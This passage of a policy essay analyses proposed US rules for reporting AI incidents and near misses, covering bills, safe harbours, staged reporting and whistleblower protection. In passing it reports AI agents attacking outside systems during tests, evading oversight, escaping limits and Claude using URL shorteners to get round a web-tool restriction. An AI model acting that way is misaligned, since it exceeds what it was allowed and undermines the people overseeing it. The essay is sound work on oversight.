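The task force is also working on a formal reporting process but does not appear to have published one yet. Its head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). President Trump gave the task force 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton used the visa applications as his example. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, dates all 20 of them to 2026, which is evidence against PJ Media's date of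 August 2025 for most of them.

The other federal measures are voluntary. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include notifying the government, but a developer can legally ignore them. The same is true of the accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September, although Trump called it "morally binding".

### The bills in Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in June, comes closest to a near-miss law. Developers would have to report certain events to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had happened. These events include a model trying to evade oversight or get into systems without permission. For the Hugging Face incident, the deadline would have been 27 July. The bill exempts some behaviour that a test was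 designed to provoke, but OpenAI's test was meant to provoke attacks on practice targets, not on another company.

The bill also has a clause for near misses. It covers an event that was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as luck or a third party's actions. The clause would exclude an attack that the developer's sandbox blocked but include one that failed because the target happened to be offline.

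The clause misses close calls inside the developer's own defences. Suppose an agent gets past two of three safeguards and the third stops it. A nuclear analyst would call that a precursor, but the developer wouldn't have to report it under this clause, because its own safeguard worked. Somebody else's spam filter stopped the Philadelphia tip, as the clause requires, but a false tip about one murder hardly poses the serious risk to national security or public safety that the clause also requires.

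The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, takes most of its definition of a critical safety incident from California. It drops the condition that loss of control must cause death or injury, a small change that would probably have covered the Hugging Face case. But the bill's definitions don't explain what "loss of control" means, so companies could still argue over milder cases.

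A third bill, S. 5601, would use federal contracts to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report, within 72 hours, anything that posed an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Congress could pass such a rule without settling how to regulate the whole industry, but the rule would mainly produce reports of espionage and theft.

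None of these is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Moran's bill was still with a House committee in July (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties had stalled.

The prospects for legislation have improved since the Democrats won both chambers in November. Chuck Schumer's spokeswoman promised an ambitious AI agenda for January, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But Trump can veto any bill, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the timing and content of legislation uncertain.

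One dispute is whether states may set their own reporting rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and the original bill would have stopped states from adding new reporting duties. Trahan's revised version would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting, but Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them.

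The industry's case for uniform rules has some force, because a developer could otherwise face deadlines of three, five, seven and 15 days for the same event. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objects that even a three-year federal ban on state rules would last "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Governments could address most of the industry's complaint by accepting the same form, while keeping their right to ask for more.

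### A deadline can't help before discovery

A seven-day deadline running from discovery would have cut only two days from the 81 that passed before the police heard about the Philadelphia tip, and only if the rule required telling the police. Moran's bill requires a report only to the Commerce Department.

Deadlines that start at discovery can reward a company for not looking. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find events it has to report, while a competitor can avoid that duty by leaving its transcripts unread. Lawmakers could start the deadline when a company knew *or should have known* about an event, but then they would have to say how much searching is enough. A direct duty to search would be clearer. For example, the law could require a developer to review a random sample of its agents' transcripts every month and report how many it read, what it looked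 for and what it found.

Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would help bring near misses to light early. One is to specify what data developers must keep, since investigators can't search deleted transcripts. The other is to make *agent attribution*, or identifying whose agent did something, more reliable. Researchers at Transluce, for example, could only presume that OpenAI's agents had attacked the Education Department's website. If agents had to connect through network addresses registered to their developer, a website's owner could call the company the same day. This would work only if the developer controlled the connection, because an agent that has escaped its limits might not identify itself.

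GovAI also wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and to cover training, testing and internal use. Most of the 2026 incidents happened at those stages, so a law limited to released products would exclude them, however early someone found them.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Voluntary reporting is quick to set up and may make people more candid, but it lets the least careful companies stay silent. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports had left incidents out of the record and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They note that American cybersecurity policy has been moving from voluntary standards towards legal duties.

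Under compulsory reporting, lawyers will study the definition of a reportable incident, and an event just outside it may go unreported. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore propose a hybrid. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others, and the public and journalists would have an easy way to report what they saw. A central body would set minimum data requirements, which agencies could adapt to their own fields.

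Wei and Heim reach a similar conclusion from nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of them have some reporting system besides independent databases. The systems differ in seven respects, including who reports, whether the law requires it, who learns the reporter's name and what happens after a report. Some industries have several systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate ones for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, while American drug regulation has one main system, MedWatch, with different forms for different people.

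These comparisons describe industry practice but don't measure which design finds the most near misses. Still, the public route looks especially useful for AI. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and Claude Code's users found the fault that sent out their email addresses. Relying on developers alone makes little sense, because they can't report problems they don't know about.

### Can a candid report be used in court?

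An honest early report might include the sentence "We left the network open, and we didn't check for three months," which would be strong evidence in a lawsuit against the company. OpenAI is already defending a lawsuit over Hugging Face. Two proposals that Crowell & Moring describe, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make it easier to sue over hacking by AI agents.

Suppose, as an invented example, that disclosing an event would cost a developer $5 million in legal claims and lost business. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the event comes out anyway, which would cost the same $5 million plus a fine. With California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, staying silent has an expected cost of $600,000 (10% of $6 million), so a developer that cared only about money would not report the event.

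Moran's bill allows penalties of up to $2 million a day. After 100 days, staying silent would have an expected cost of $20.5 million, much more than reporting. But if the chance of exposure were only 1%, that figure would fall to about $2 million and silence would again be cheaper, so even a heavy fine is a weak incentive to report when discovery is unlikely.

A *safe harbour* lowers the cost of reporting. If it cut that cost from $5 million to $500,000, reporting would be slightly cheaper than silence, even with California's fine and a 10% chance of exposure. But a safe harbour can't protect a company's reputation, so for some events no legal protection would be enough.

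Critics object that immunity shields negligence. A company could leave its tests connected to the internet, report each break-in promptly, and never pay for the damage. Moran's bill tries to prevent this by protecting the report rather than the conduct. Nobody could use the report, or material made solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer, but the developer would still be liable if somebody proved the case with independently obtained information.

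In AI, however, the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A court could still obtain the transcripts, because the developer recorded them during the test and not for the report. But a victim has to know about the incident before asking for them, and the bill would exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests and would not require anyone to tell the victim. A safe harbour should therefore apply only if the developer has told everyone affected by the incident.

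The bill also goes further than it needs to. It would forbid any government to use reported information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still act to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, but the line between preventing a risk and regulating a company is unclear, and a developer's lawyers would test it.

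The case for protecting reports is strongest for near misses, because nobody has been hurt and so nobody loses compensation if the report stays out of court. When someone has been hurt, protecting the report can leave the victim worse off. American aviation already makes this distinction by excluding accidents from its protection for pilots' reports. AI law could fully protect prompt reports of near misses, protect reports of harm only partly, and withdraw protection from anyone who conceals evidence or repeats a fault they had promised to fix.

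GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours before adopting them widely. That is sensible, because nobody has shown that they make AI developers more candid. A pilot could compare companies' reports with independent checks of transcripts to see whether companies disclose a larger share of their near misses.

### Who should receive the reports?

A regulator can order a company to fix a problem, and using one agency avoids duplicate work. But a company will write more guardedly to an agency that can punish it. Moran's bill would still give every role to the Commerce Department, which would receive the confidential reports, investigate with subpoenas, order corrective action and impose penalties for breaking the reporting rules.

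Dixon and Frase would create an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, and GovAI would require independent investigations of serious near misses as well. An investigator separate from the regulator could also examine whether the regulator had missed a warning. The argument against a new agency is that it would take years to build and would compete for staff with the companies it investigated.

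The FRONTIER Act would give private auditors some of this work. Licensed verifiers would continually assess the largest developers and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a suitable fix. That gives verifiers a good reason to record weaknesses, but also a reason to list every conceivable one, which could bury the important ones. A verifier that had approved a developer's safeguards would also be a poor choice to investigate their failure.

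Whoever receives the reports has to decide how much to publish. Publishing a report immediately can expose a weakness before anyone has repaired it, but other developers can't learn from a report that is never published. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. It would be more useful to send other developers a description of the hazard within days and publish a fuller account after the repair.

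### Too many reports

A low threshold brings in warnings early but can overwhelm the people who read them. Moran's bill could easily produce too many reports, because its clause on model behaviour covers any attempt to "circumvent safeguards", without requiring a serious risk as its near-miss clause does. Claude's use of URL shorteners to get round a limit on its web tool would arguably qualify. If agents did that a thousand times a week, the Commerce Department could receive a thousand reports a week unless its guidelines let developers combine them.

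The number of near misses alone isn't a good reason to exempt them from reporting. NASA screens more than 10,000 aviation reports a month, so a few hundred from AI developers would be manageable. The rules should probably set two deadlines. Developers could report a near miss within days if it defeated an important safeguard or reached an outside system, and summarise the rest monthly, listing each fault once with the number of runs in which it appeared. American rules for automated vehicles already give companies longer to report minor crashes than serious ones.

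### A short notice, then the full account

Under *staged reporting*, a company sends a brief notice before it understands an event and fills in the rest later, so it doesn't have to choose between reporting promptly and reporting accurately. Moran's bill would require developers to supplement their reports as they learned more, and would direct the Commerce Department to design its rules for cases where facts are still missing. The EU's Code goes further by setting a timetable. It calls for an initial report, an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

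The first notice should state what the agent did, when it happened, whose systems it reached and whether the activity has stopped. It should also give the date of the first alert and the date a manager confirmed the incident, and list the records the company has preserved. The notice can leave the cause blank, as Anthropic's July report should have.

Early notices can also become a formality. Cruise met its deadline with a report that left out the most important fact. A staged rule therefore needs to list the minimum facts that the first notice must include, and it should treat honest mistakes differently from knowing omissions. A developer that mistakenly reports three affected companies and later corrects the figure to four should face no penalty, but it should lose its safe harbour if it knew about the fourth and left it out.

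### Employees who report

An employee may know about a near miss months before the company admits it, or know that a manager decided not to investigate. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to whoever reported a concern. Similar protections may come to Utah, where the Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* combined safety plans with whistleblower protection. Fiefia withdrew his proposal in 2026 but told the panel Keith covered that he would bring it back in the next session.

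Broad whistleblower protection could let employees reveal trade secrets or use a safety complaint in an unrelated dispute with their manager. A law can limit both risks by protecting reports to a designated agency but not leaks to competitors or the press.

California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor would not qualify, and an engineer who sets up test networks might not. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who noticed that a test had been connected to the internet for a month, with no known harm, would struggle to meet either condition. A near-miss law would need to protect that engineer for reporting the open connection itself.
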